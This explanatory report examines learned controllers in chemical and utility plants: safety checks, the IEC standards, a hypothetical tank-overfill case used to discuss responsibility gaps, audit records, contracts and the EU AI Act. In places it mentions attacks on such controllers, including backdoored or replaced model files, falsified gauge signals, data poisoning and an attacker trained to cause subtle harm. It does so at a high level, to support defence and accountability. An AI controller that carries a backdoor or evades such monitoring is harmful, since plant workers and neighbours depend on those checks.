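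At one operating point with a high feed rate, the agent without the check began to mistake the column's drifting purity for its target in six of ten runs. The check cut the accumulated error in the worst runs from about 11.5 to 0.77, which is roughly twice the typical error for a model predictive controller (MPC).

Rosenthal's check contained the drift but did not reverse it. The first drifting targets passed because each looked safe for the next 30 minutes. By the time the program started blocking targets, the last ones it had accepted had also drifted. In one case, it rejected the agent's attempt to return to the correct purity because the simulation showed this would require a negative flow. A one-line change to the agent's prompt prevented the drift in all ten runs.

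In a larger set of runs, the program blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals. Of these blocks, 534 occurred because the engineers' purity target of 99% was also the upper safety limit, so the column broke the limit whenever it overshot the target by even a few hundredths of a percentage point. At one operating point with a low feed rate, this ended all 50 runs at the first step. Still, 318 of the 590 blocks replaced a wrong target with the right one, and in some conditions control improved as a result.

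The experiment gives good evidence that a simple check can contain a misbehaving agent, and that a badly placed limit can make a plant impossible to run. The evidence is weaker for real plants, because the program had an exact copy of the column and knew its true state. A real check would have to rely on an approximate model and on gauges that may be wrong.

In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) tested a program that checks a trained policy before installation. It searches for the conditions in which the policy starts to fail, such as greater sensor noise or longer delays, then recommends using the policy, rejecting it or leaving the process to a conventional controller. They tried the program on a simulated paper machine and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 52 measurements and 12 adjustable inputs that has been a benchmark since 1993.

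Of the policies the program approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative method. The program fell back on conventional control in 11.4% of runs. Its advantage depended on knowing the operating conditions in advance. When conditions differed from the specification by 10%, the share of unsafe policies rose to 7.2%, and at 30% it reached 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced the share at 30% to 9.2%.

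Jang and colleagues count a policy as unsafe only if it fails in more than 5% of test conditions, so a policy that they count as safe may still fail in one condition out of 20. On the paper machine, the safety limits apply to the paper's weight and moisture, which are matters of quality. The results are useful for choosing between controllers, but they cannot provide the demand rate for a layers-of-protection analysis. They also describe average safety, whereas Bloor and colleagues say that process plants typically need a controller to stay within its limits at every step, during training as well as after installation.

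Conventional controllers did worse than the approved policies on the same measure: 22.3% for PID, 18.7% for ordinary MPC and 11.2% for a robust version of MPC. A fallback controller is easier to understand than a neural network, but it may also fail in the conditions that made the learned controller fail, so engineers have to test it under those conditions.

An older approach builds the restriction into the controller itself. Ramasubramanian, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, update a linear controller as it runs while keeping this ratio below a fixed number:

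size of the process deviation / size of the disturbance < γ

They prove that, under their assumptions, each update keeps this property. They also tested the controller on a Tennessee Eastman model under hostile disturbances and a denial-of-service attack. The guarantee is useful, but it limits deviations only in proportion to the size of the disturbance. If γ is 2, a disturbance of size 5 can cause a deviation of nearly 10. A strong enough attack can therefore still push the process past a fixed limit, so the plant would still need a shutdown system.

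### What the safety standards cover

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to safety instrumented systems (SIS) in the process industries. Under IEC 61511, engineers should keep the SIS separate enough from ordinary control that a control failure cannot compromise it, and should assess the SIS for security weaknesses. The learned controllers at Yokkaichi and elsewhere are consistent with this separation because they work outside the SIS. Plant operators have to follow either standard only if a law, regulator or contract requires it.

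IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 are both older than the current generation of learned controllers. The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on Part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The IEC 61511 document set that IEC released in February 2026 still contains the 2016 edition with a 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026).

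The new edition of IEC 61508 will refer to AI by "software technology class", a scheme from TR 5469. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no known methods would reduce the risk of class III enough. According to TR 5469, deep-learning models are more likely to fall into class II or III. Under the draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the standard applies to class I software, and to class II only together with a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover class III software, but it can still apply to the hardware that runs it.

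TR 5469 also sorts AI by how it is used. Level A is AI inside a safety system, and level B is AI that engineers use only to develop one. Level C is AI outside the safety system that can still affect it indirectly, and level D is AI kept separate enough that it cannot affect the safety system.

A learned controller for the tank looks like level C, because TR 5469's example of that level is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. TR 5469 identifies no adequate set of methods for a class III model at level C. But according to a note, level C includes AI that clearly provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical, and a controller that can overfill a tank hardly fits that description. A supplier might argue for level D because the SIS is separate, in which case existing safety methods would be enough for any class.

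The choice of level also affects retraining, because in the report's example table a model may keep learning during operation only at level D. A plant operator should therefore ask which level the supplier has assumed and why. A separate SIS does not by itself determine the level if the controller can make the SIS act more often.

TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is meant to turn this description into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists conventional safety functions around an AI system among the subjects of Part 1, and BSI says the work includes general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. If IEC 61508 keeps the draft wording, anyone who wants to put a class II model inside a safety system will depend on TS 22440.

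According to IEC, Part 2 of the new IEC 61508 adds requirements on common-cause failures, the problem created by the shared gauge. Part 1 requires engineers to consider malicious action in their hazard and risk analysis, but refers them elsewhere for security requirements.

It mainly refers them to IEC 62443, the series of standards for industrial security. The series divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the controlled connections between zones. *Can AI Be Trusted in Industrial Automation?* (Thermos, 2026) argues that data pipelines, model stores and the computers that run a model belong in this scheme as soon as they influence how the plant operates. For the tank, the SIS, the DCS and the learned controller would each have their own zone. The conduit from the learned controller's zone to the DCS's zone might carry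 only a setpoint between 45% and 55%.

Zones limit where an intruder can go, but they do not check whether a permitted setpoint is safe. Thermos acknowledges that a system can meet important security requirements and still produce unsafe recommendations, so Thermos calls for separate tests with corrupted data, abnormal process states and altered models. Thermos writes for a security company, which has an interest in such tests, but the point follows from the filter's failure when a gauge reading was false.

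### The price of protection

Every safeguard reduces performance somewhat. The most profitable operating point often lies near a limit, so a filter that keeps the process away from the limit also removes part of the gain that justified the learned controller. A plant that falls back on conventional control loses the model's benefit until it switches back.

An SIS can also trip when nothing is wrong. If each of three level switches trips by mistake once in 20 years, and any one of them can close the tank's inlet, the plant has a false shutdown about every seven years. Requiring two switches to trip makes false shutdowns rare, but then two faulty or falsified switches can prevent a necessary one. Shutdowns also carry risks, because restarting takes the plant through unusual conditions. An intruder who only wants to stop production can falsify a high reading, which causes the SIS to shut the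 plant down as designed.

The least visible harm is the kind that no shutdown limit covers. A valve that moves half a point up and down every minute barely changes the tank's level and keeps the tank within every limit, but it reverses direction more than a million times a year and may wear out early. A controller at a water utility might add slightly too little disinfectant while every level, flow and pressure looks normal. Pasikhani and colleagues trained an attacker that aimed for this kind of result.

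Engineers cannot prevent such harm by adding another trip, because no single reading is dangerous. They can instead count valve movements, compare laboratory samples with the model's predictions, and limit totals over weeks as well as values at one moment. These checks are slow, so a spoiled batch may leave the plant before they reveal the cause.

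## Who is responsible when a learned controller causes harm?

When a learned controller causes harm, the plant operator should usually answer for it first, because the operator chose to run a hazardous process and to let the controller run part of it. Other companies and people may also deserve blame, but the evidence against them may be hard to obtain. An accountability gap exists when no one can fairly or practically be held accountable for a harm. Philosophers disagree about whether learning machines create such gaps or make old ones more visible.

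### An overfilled tank

The arguments are easier to test on an invented accident at the tank used earlier to compare safeguards. The tank receives 100 litres a minute with its outlet valve half open, holds 20 litres per percentage point of level, and spills at 95%. The liquid is now a flammable solvent, and a learned controller sets the valve.

In March, the supplier installs an updated model. The supplier trained it only on the past year's records, when the inflow stayed between 90 and 110 litres a minute. The old version had also been trained on higher flows. In April, a manager increases production and the inflow rises to 120. Meanwhile, a deposit on the level gauge makes it read six points low. The new model leaves the valve half open, so the level rises by one point a minute.

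The rise begins at a true level of 56%, which the gauge shows as 50%. After 20 minutes, the control-room operator notices that the valve has not moved, but the controller has often done odd things that turned out well. The alarm sounds at a reading of 85%, when the true level is 91% and the tank is four minutes from spilling. The control-room operator phones an engineer for advice and takes over after seven minutes, by which time about 60 litres have spilled. The safety instrumented system (SIS) never acts because it uses the same gauge and trips at a reading of 92%, or a true level of 98%.

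| Party | Knew | Controlled | Could have prevented the spill by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The new training data stopped at 110 litres a minute | Training data, tests and the update | Testing at higher flows, or telling the plant about the limit |
| Integrator, which connected the model to the plant | The controller, alarm and SIS shared a gauge | Connections, output limits and fallback | Switching to a PID loop above 110 litres a minute |
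| Plant operator | The tank's hazards and the shared gauge | Whether to use the controller, accept updates and pay for separate sensors | Giving the SIS its own gauge |
| Manager | Production would rise and the gauge was due for a check | Production rate and maintenance schedule | Checking the gauge and asking the supplier about the new rate |
| Control-room operator | The reading was rising and the valve was not moving | The switch to manual control | Taking over within four minutes of the alarm |

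The update, the higher inflow, the faulty gauge and the hesitation were all necessary for the spill. The old model would have opened the valve to 60%, and the new one would have handled an inflow of 110. With an accurate gauge, the SIS would have closed the inlet in time. Everyone involved can therefore truthfully say that the tank would not have spilled without someone else's mistake.

The supplier knew the limits of the training data and the manager knew the production plan, but nobody knew both.

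### Blame for what a machine has learned

The idea of a responsibility gap comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. An operating manual normally transfers control of a machine from its maker to its user by stating what the machine will do. For example, the person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

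Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement. In one example, a lift system that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale, and the user had no control over it. Because reinforcement learning works by trial and error, Matthias regards errors as part of the method, not defects that a better programmer would have removed.

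The argument is weaker for a controller that finishes learning before it reaches the plant, because engineers can test the fixed version, though not in every state. The supplier of the tank's controller could not have predicted that the valve would stay exactly half open, but it knew the highest flow in the training data, and that was enough to foresee that the model might fail at higher flows.

Matthias also assumes that society cannot do without learning machines, because simpler programs cannot do their work. This is often untrue of process plants. At Yokkaichi, people adjusted the valves by hand before the learned controller took over, and Evonik Oxeno saves steam with a model that only gives advice. A company that had a more predictable option has to explain why it did not use it. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning lift without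 advertising its dangers. The supplier failed in the same way when it did not mention the 110-litre limit.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, describes an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle and sends it out without trying to identify the risks. The engineer cannot predict or control what the vehicle does, but is plainly to blame when it injures someone. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious, and challenges those who believe in such gaps to say when that happens.

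The tank could overfill without anyone deserving blame. Suppose the supplier had tested the model at 120 litres a minute, and the plant had given the SIS its own gauge, checked every instrument and trained its staff. A rare combination of readings could still make the model overfill the tank while the SIS valve happened to stick. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses a reply by the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges also sometimes collapse without anyone being at fault. Society accepts this if engineers have made the risk as low as is technically feasible.

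Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes an answer to the hardest part of the problem. Engineers have established standards of care for bridges, but it is still unclear what counts as reasonable care for a machine whose behaviour its makers cannot fully predict. For the tank, someone would have to decide how far beyond the expected inflow the supplier should test and how many combinations of readings are enough.

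Königs also argues that blameless gaps would do little harm, since careless people could still be blamed and would still have a reason to take care. Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that a gap nobody needs to worry about makes no sense. Tigard (2020) rejects the assumption, shared by pessimists and optimists, that technology creates such a gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. Oimann and Tollon point out in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that part of this dispute is about the nature of responsibility and is older than AI.

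Königs has the better argument about most plant accidents, in which somebody will have skipped a test or ignored a warning. But the threat of blame encourages care only if others can find out who was careless.

### Many hands

Königs deliberately sets aside the difficulty of dividing responsibility among many people. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this "problem of many hands" in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, describes four levels at which the problem arises. No single person in a company makes all the decisions about a program, different groups write its parts, the program depends on other programs, and faults in the hardware can look like faults in the code.

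The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, is a standard example of the problem of many hands, where responsibility is hard to assign because many people contributed to the harm. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, lists two software errors, a failed microswitch and fewer safety features than on earlier models as contributing factors. The machine had no learned component, so conventional plants face this problem too.

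Learned controllers involve additional people, who choose the data, build the simulator, set the reward and decide when a model is good enough. Cooper and colleagues note that developers often start from ready-made models, which many people helped build. A supplier may therefore be unable to say where part of its own product came from.

Nissenbaum's other barriers are the habit of treating software errors as inevitable, blaming the computer, and sellers who keep ownership of software while refusing liability for it. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning makes the first two excuses more plausible, because people expect a statistical model to be wrong sometimes. A supplier that promises a controller will keep the level within limits 99.9% of the time could present the spill as part of the remaining 0.1%. That is almost nine hours a year, long enough to overfill a tank. The error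 rate does not excuse anyone, because people decided it was acceptable and chose what protection to put around it.

### Blame on the nearest person

When control is spread among many people, blame may fall on whoever was closest to the accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

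Elish's main industrial example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. But a relief valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away, and back-up water could not get through because workers had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. Nothing in the control room showed the position of those valves.

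The operators also had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level and had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they wrongly concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining back-up pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of the core melted.

Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The president's commission identified systemic problems, but it also wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that blaming them hides other people's decisions. The control room's designers had left out vital information. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks without shutting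 the reactor down, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

An investigation of the overfilled tank could go the same way. The DCS would show an alarm, then seven minutes in which the control-room operator did not take over. The plant would have no comparable record of the supplier's choice of training data. The control-room operator made a mistake, but the plant operator had left staff to decide for themselves when unusual behaviour justified stopping the controller. The operators' phone calls about stopping the AI at Yokkaichi suggest that this uncertainty is realistic.

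An essay published by AIhub, a website about AI research, adds that people make the continual corrections that prevent most failures, while the AI gets credit for being reliable. In a plant, operators' overrides are the clearest record of these corrections. If a company does not count overrides, the model will look more dependable than it is, and an operator who misses one correction will look unusually careless.

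### A company that must answer without being at fault

Blame is only one part of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four:

- A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame, as in the version of the accident where everyone took care.
- A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their actions to one another. The control-room operator, for example, could not tell the next shift why the valve stayed half open.
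- A public accountability gap exists when public bodies cannot explain their decisions to citizens. This would matter if the tank belonged to a city's water utility and the supplier kept the model secret.
- An active responsibility gap exists when people do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unwilling to fulfil it. A manager who looked only at the production figures would be an example.

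Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise "solutionism", the belief that a new technical tool or legal rule can close all four gaps. Better explanations of the model, for example, might help the control-room operator but would not change the manager's priorities. Compensation would help the neighbours but might leave them without an explanation.

Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that there is an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. The argument draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be wrong to walk away as if the death had nothing to do with them. Kiener argues that anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it. They owe the victims an acknowledgement and an explanation of what they did to prevent the harm, and can avoid blame by showing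 that they took proper care.

By this test, all five parties may have to answer for the spill. Neighbours would then have five parties to question, each able to explain only part of what happened. Kiener accepts that so much responsibility is hard to handle in practice.

The company that runs a process plant, often under a licence, is the obvious place to start when assigning responsibility. It is already responsible for hazards it did not cause, such as a crack in a pipe that another company made. It chose the suppliers, it profits from the process, and it can demand explanations from its contractors and staff that the plant's neighbours cannot. Its responsibility does not depend on anyone having predicted the failure, so using a learned controller does not undermine it. The company's exact legal duties depend on the country and the type of plant.

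Cooper and colleagues support strict liability, under which a party must pay for harm even if nobody proves it was at fault. They argue that this moves the cost of bad luck from victims to those best placed to prevent the harm. For the shared gauge, that is the plant operator. But only the supplier could easily have revealed the limits of the training data. If the operator had to pay for everything and couldn't recover some of the money from the supplier, the supplier would have too little reason to be careful.

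### How to reconstruct a decision

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two more precise ideas, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Epistemic gaps, which are gaps in knowledge, are the most practical obstacle after a plant accident. Somebody may well be to blame, but investigators cannot show who unless the plant kept the right records.

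| Record | What to keep | What it could establish about the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Readings as the model received them and, separately, as they left the instruments | Whether the gauge was wrong or someone altered its signal |
| Outputs | The model's request, the command after any limits, and the actual valve position | Whether the model, a limit or the valve kept the outlet half open |
| Model version | A copy of the exact file, its cryptographic hash and its settings | Whether the March update was running |
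| Active limits | Output ranges, alarm settings, fallback rules and every change to them | Whether anyone had weakened a safeguard |
| Overrides | Who took over or changed a setting, when, and what the screen showed | What the control-room operator could have known |

With these records, an investigator can replay the decision by feeding the stored inputs x into the stored model π and comparing the result with the recorded output u:

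difference = u − π(x)

If the difference is zero, the installed model probably produced the command, and investigators can examine its training and inputs. If not, someone may have altered the model or the records, or some of the inputs may be missing. Some networks carry information from one step to the next, so the plant has to save that internal state too.

Storing a controller's inputs is affordable. The controller on ENEOS's crude unit reads up to 930 sensors, and saving every reading each second as an eight-byte number would take about 0.64 gigabytes a day, or 235 gigabytes a year. An ordinary historian may still not record enough for an accurate replay, because many historians save a new value only when a reading has changed by more than a set amount. If that amount is 1% and the model's gain on the reading is 3, a replay could be wrong by 3% of the valve's range.

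For a language-model agent, the plant also needs to save all the text the agent read, because a replay may produce a different answer. Kuntz (2026), in *Who's Liable When Industrial AI Agents Go Wrong?*, recommends recording an agent's instructions, tools, data and results, and naming a person responsible for each agent. Kuntz is an executive at Augmentir, which sells industrial agents, but wants to bar generative AI from controlling equipment. CISA warns that a robust audit trail of AI decisions may be hard to produce, even though regulations may require one.

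### When an attack looks like an accident

Good records may still support several explanations. The tank overflowed at 95% while the gauge read 89%, so the gauge signal was six percentage points low. Checking the flows against the level would not have revealed this earlier, because a constant error does not change how fast the reading rises. Wear, an attack or a design error could all have produced the same records.

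| Trace | Wear or drift | Attack | Design error | Evidence that could decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level reads six points low | Deposit on the gauge | An intruder altered the signal | Wrong calibration constant | Inspection of the gauge and the signal recorded at the instrument |
| Valve stays half open at high inflow | The plant has moved outside the training range | Backdoor or replaced model file | The reward penalises valve movements too heavily | Archived model, training data and reward |
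| Alarm comes too late | Same deposit | An intruder changed the alarm setting | Alarm set too high for the speed of the process | History of alarm settings |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. An intruder might notice the faulty gauge and wait for a day of high inflow. Investigators who found the deposit would be able to explain the low reading and might stop looking for other causes.

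Some of the evidence disappears quickly. Cleaning the gauge removes the deposit, and restarting a computer can erase traces of an intruder in its memory. Before resuming production, managers therefore need to let investigators copy the computers' data and photograph the equipment. The plant should also send its logs to storage that neither the controller nor its administrators can alter, or an intruder could change the record of the accident.

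Each company also has a reason to prefer one explanation. The supplier would benefit if the cause were a dirty gauge, and the plant operator would benefit if it were a bad update. An attack might let both present themselves as victims, but they would still have to explain how the intruder got in.

The supplier often holds the records that would settle who is responsible, including the training data, the reward, pre-release test results and sometimes the only copies of old models. If the model runs in the supplier's cloud, the supplier holds its logs too. The plant operator can then prove that a valve stayed half open but not why the model kept it there. Cooper and colleagues note that suppliers of such systems refuse independent audits, citing trade secrecy. A supplier may also delete old versions of the model or go out of business.

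Investigators do not always need to see the supplier's secrets, because an independent expert could run the archived model on the accident data at the supplier's premises and report only the results. To make this possible, the plant operator can have a third party store each model version with its training range and test results. The plant operator has to arrange this before the first update, because the supplier may delete the old version afterwards.

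### Contracts and insurance

Contracts determine how much of its loss a plant operator can recover from its suppliers. Cooper and colleagues describe how the software industry has long denied liability in licences and terms of service. Large industrial customers can negotiate better terms, but these contracts are seldom public, so it is hard to know how companies usually divide the risk of learned control.

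A limit on liability can weaken a supplier's reason to prevent accidents. Suppose a serious spill would cost 10 million dollars, and the contract limits the supplier's share to 200,000. An extra test costing 50,000 would reduce the chance of a spill by one percentage point. The test would reduce the total expected loss by 100,000 but the supplier's by only 2,000, so the supplier would skip it unless the contract required it or the supplier's reputation was at stake. The same problem arises whenever the limit is far below the possible damage.

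The plant operator can write the test into the contract. The contract could also require the supplier to state the training range of each version, give notice of updates, keep records for a fixed period and help with investigations. The user can tell from the stated range when the supplier's assurances apply, as the user of an ordinary machine can from the operating manual in Matthias's account.

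A supplier could also use such a clause to shift responsibility unfairly. An operator can easily monitor a limit of 110 litres a minute, but a promise to use a model only in "conditions represented in the training data" is much harder to keep when the model has hundreds of inputs, because every reading can be normal while the combination is new. If only the supplier can detect new combinations, the contract should require the supplier to provide a monitor and take responsibility for the monitor's failures.

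Insurance can pay for damage without settling who was to blame, but the cause may still determine whether the policy applies. Property policies often exclude some damage from cyberattacks, while cyber policies often exclude physical damage. A plant with both could find that neither covers a spill caused by falsified readings. If nobody can tell whether the cause was an attack, a deposit or a design error, the insurers may dispute which of them should pay. Before closing the loop, a plant operator can reduce this risk by asking its insurers to confirm in writing how they would treat each cause and what records they would need.

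## What does the law require of plant operators and suppliers?

Plant operators in the EU, the United States and Britain may use a learned model to control a process, but they already have the same safety duties for it as for any other controller. The EU has also passed rules specifically for AI, but their main requirements will not bind industrial systems until December 2027 at the earliest and will probably leave out many learned controllers in chemical plants.

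The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its requirements for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The table shows the current dates. A regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive takes effect through national laws, which can differ.

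| EU law | What begins | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Seveso III Directive | Major-accident duties for sites with large amounts of dangerous substances | June 2015 |
| NIS2 Directive | Cybersecurity duties for utilities, refineries, chemical makers and others | October 2024, though several countries passed their laws late |
| AI Act | Support for staff training in AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers' reports of exploited weaknesses and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
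| Product Liability Directive | New liability rules for products sold or first used after this date | 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Safety requirements for new machinery | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act | High-risk rules for utilities and other listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Remaining security requirements for digital products | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

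### When a utility's controller is high-risk

The AI Act applies to software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. A neural-network policy fits that description, while a PID formula written by an engineer does not. The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of how it is used or because of the product it is part of.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. One entry covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat this list as exhaustive. It does not include chemical manufacturing or oil refining. The Commission does include plants that refine and treat natural gas, so the entry could cover a European plant like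 the Fadhili gas plant, but not one like the Kawasaki refinery.

Under the draft, the entry also applies only if a member state has formally identified the plant operator as a critical entity, a provider of essential services under a separate EU directive on resilience. Member states had until July 2026 to identify these entities. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the result a "narrow gateway" in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. A supplier may not know which customers are critical entities, because they can keep their status confidential. The Commission suggests that these customers ask for a compliant system in their contracts.

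The hardest question is whether a controller counts as a safety component. Under the Commission's May draft, AI in critical infrastructure would count if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. An AI pressure sensor in a water network would qualify, but software that only improves efficiency or cuts costs would not. The Commission would also consider whether a back-up system could prevent harm, so a separate safety instrumented system (SIS) could help keep a controller out of the high-risk class.

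The Act's definition of a safety component is broader, because it has always included components whose failure endangers people or property. In July 2026, legislators clarified in the new Article 6(1a) that AI used solely for matters such as performance optimisation, where safety is not involved, is not a safety component. But Article 6(1b) makes an exception for any system "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety".

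The difference matters for a model that sets the dose of disinfectant at a waterworks to save chemicals. If the dose is too low, people may fall ill even though every pipe and pump is intact. The model would probably fail the European Commission's test of protecting physical integrity, but it meets the test in Article 6(1b). The article should prevail because it is law, whereas the Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, a recital (an explanatory passage) in the original Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that the infrastructure does not need to function, so a supplier could argue that an ordinary controller never counts as one.

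The final guidelines may settle this. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines*, a newsletter article, reports that the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of 2026. The guidelines also need to clarify how to classify maintenance forecasts. The draft lists detecting dangerous wear as a safety function, but excludes a tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines because the existing safety systems work independently of it.

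The European Commission looks at a system's intended purpose when classifying it, so a model that advises on a listed safety function can be high-risk even if a control-room operator approves every action. A supplier can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but adding an approval button is not enough to qualify. The Commission also assesses linked components, including AI agents, together, so a supplier cannot avoid the rules by dividing one safety function among several programs.

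### Pressure vessels, explosive atmospheres and machinery

A chemical plant's controller can still become high-risk through product law. This happens if the controller is a product covered by EU safety legislation, or a safety component of one, and that legislation requires an independent body to assess the product. The relevant laws include those on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres (ATEX).

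The European Commission's AI Act help site gives two examples of safety components with a protective purpose: a system that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown, and one that monitors gas concentrations and orders a shutdown. The Commission's draft guidance on products also covers systems that are safety components because of what could happen if they fail. It gives the example of a model that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the model is a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or explosion or produce carbon monoxide. The Commission counts model drift and late responses as possible failures.

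By the same reasoning, a learned burner controller that a manufacturer supplies as part of an industrial boiler could be high-risk from August 2028. The classification is less clear when a plant operator buys software and connects it to an existing distillation column. The Commission's draft covers add-ons and remote services, but only if the AI is part of a regulated product or intended to be. EU pressure-equipment law covers vessels and assemblies that manufacturers sell, and excludes industrial installations that a user assembles on site under its own responsibility. A European version of the Yokkaichi controller would therefore probably not be high-risk on this basis, unless its supplier intended it as part of a particular regulated product.

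ATEX law covers control devices outside the explosive area if equipment inside depends on or benefits from them for protection against explosions. A controller may therefore be covered even if its computer sits in a safe room.

Pumps, compressors and mixers come under the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Intertek, a product-testing company, emphasizes in *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* that this date has not changed. In July 2026, however, legislators took machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime and told the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should then not need separate assessments under both laws.

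Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change because AI increasingly performs functions once performed by mechanical safeguards. But the amending regulation requires a consistent level of protection, so the concern will be justified only if the Commission's text is weaker or late. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Manufacturers may dispute whether this rule covers a model that stops learning before delivery. A model that only finds an efficient pump speed, with separate protection against overheating, would probably not count as ensuring a safety function.

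### Duties of the provider and the deployer

Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer is the company that uses it. The supplier of a learned controller is usually the provider, and the plant operator is usually the deployer. A plant operator is both if it builds a controller for itself, or if it commissions one and puts it into service under its own name.

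A provider of a high-risk system has to identify its risks, use suitable training and test data, and document the design. The system has to log events automatically and allow people to oversee it. Article 15 requires resilience against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. These categories cover most of the attacks on learned controllers described earlier. In July 2026, legislators added a provision under which a product that meets the relevant requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also satisfies Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

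The provider must assess the system against these requirements before supplying it. For AI in utilities, the provider can do this without an outside body. Similarly, at Yokkaichi, the only visible evaluators were the project's own partners.

The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

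The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If the system presents a risk, the deployer must stop using it and inform the provider. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The operators' phone calls at Yokkaichi showed why authority matters. The deployer must also keep any input data it controls relevant and representative.

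Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. This may be too short for a plant, because a fouled valve can take more than a year to reach its limit. By then, the operator could lawfully have deleted the records of how the controller first responded.

Suppliers and plant operators must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI for every learned controller, whether or not it is high-risk. The July amendment weakened this duty. Companies no longer have to ensure that staff have sufficient knowledge, and the law expressly does not require them to guarantee any individual's level of knowledge.

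### When retraining turns a deployer into a provider

*European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a commentary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, warns that companies that modify or rebrand a high-risk system may take on the provider's duties. Article 25 of the AI Act imposes these duties on a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

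Retraining is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Suppose a supplier assessed a tank controller for inflows of 90 to 110 litres a minute and planned for annual retraining on new data if the model kept the same inputs and passed a fixed set of tests. A utility that retrains within those terms remains a deployer. If its engineers train the model for 130 litres a minute, remove an input and skip the tests, the utility probably becomes the provider of the new version.

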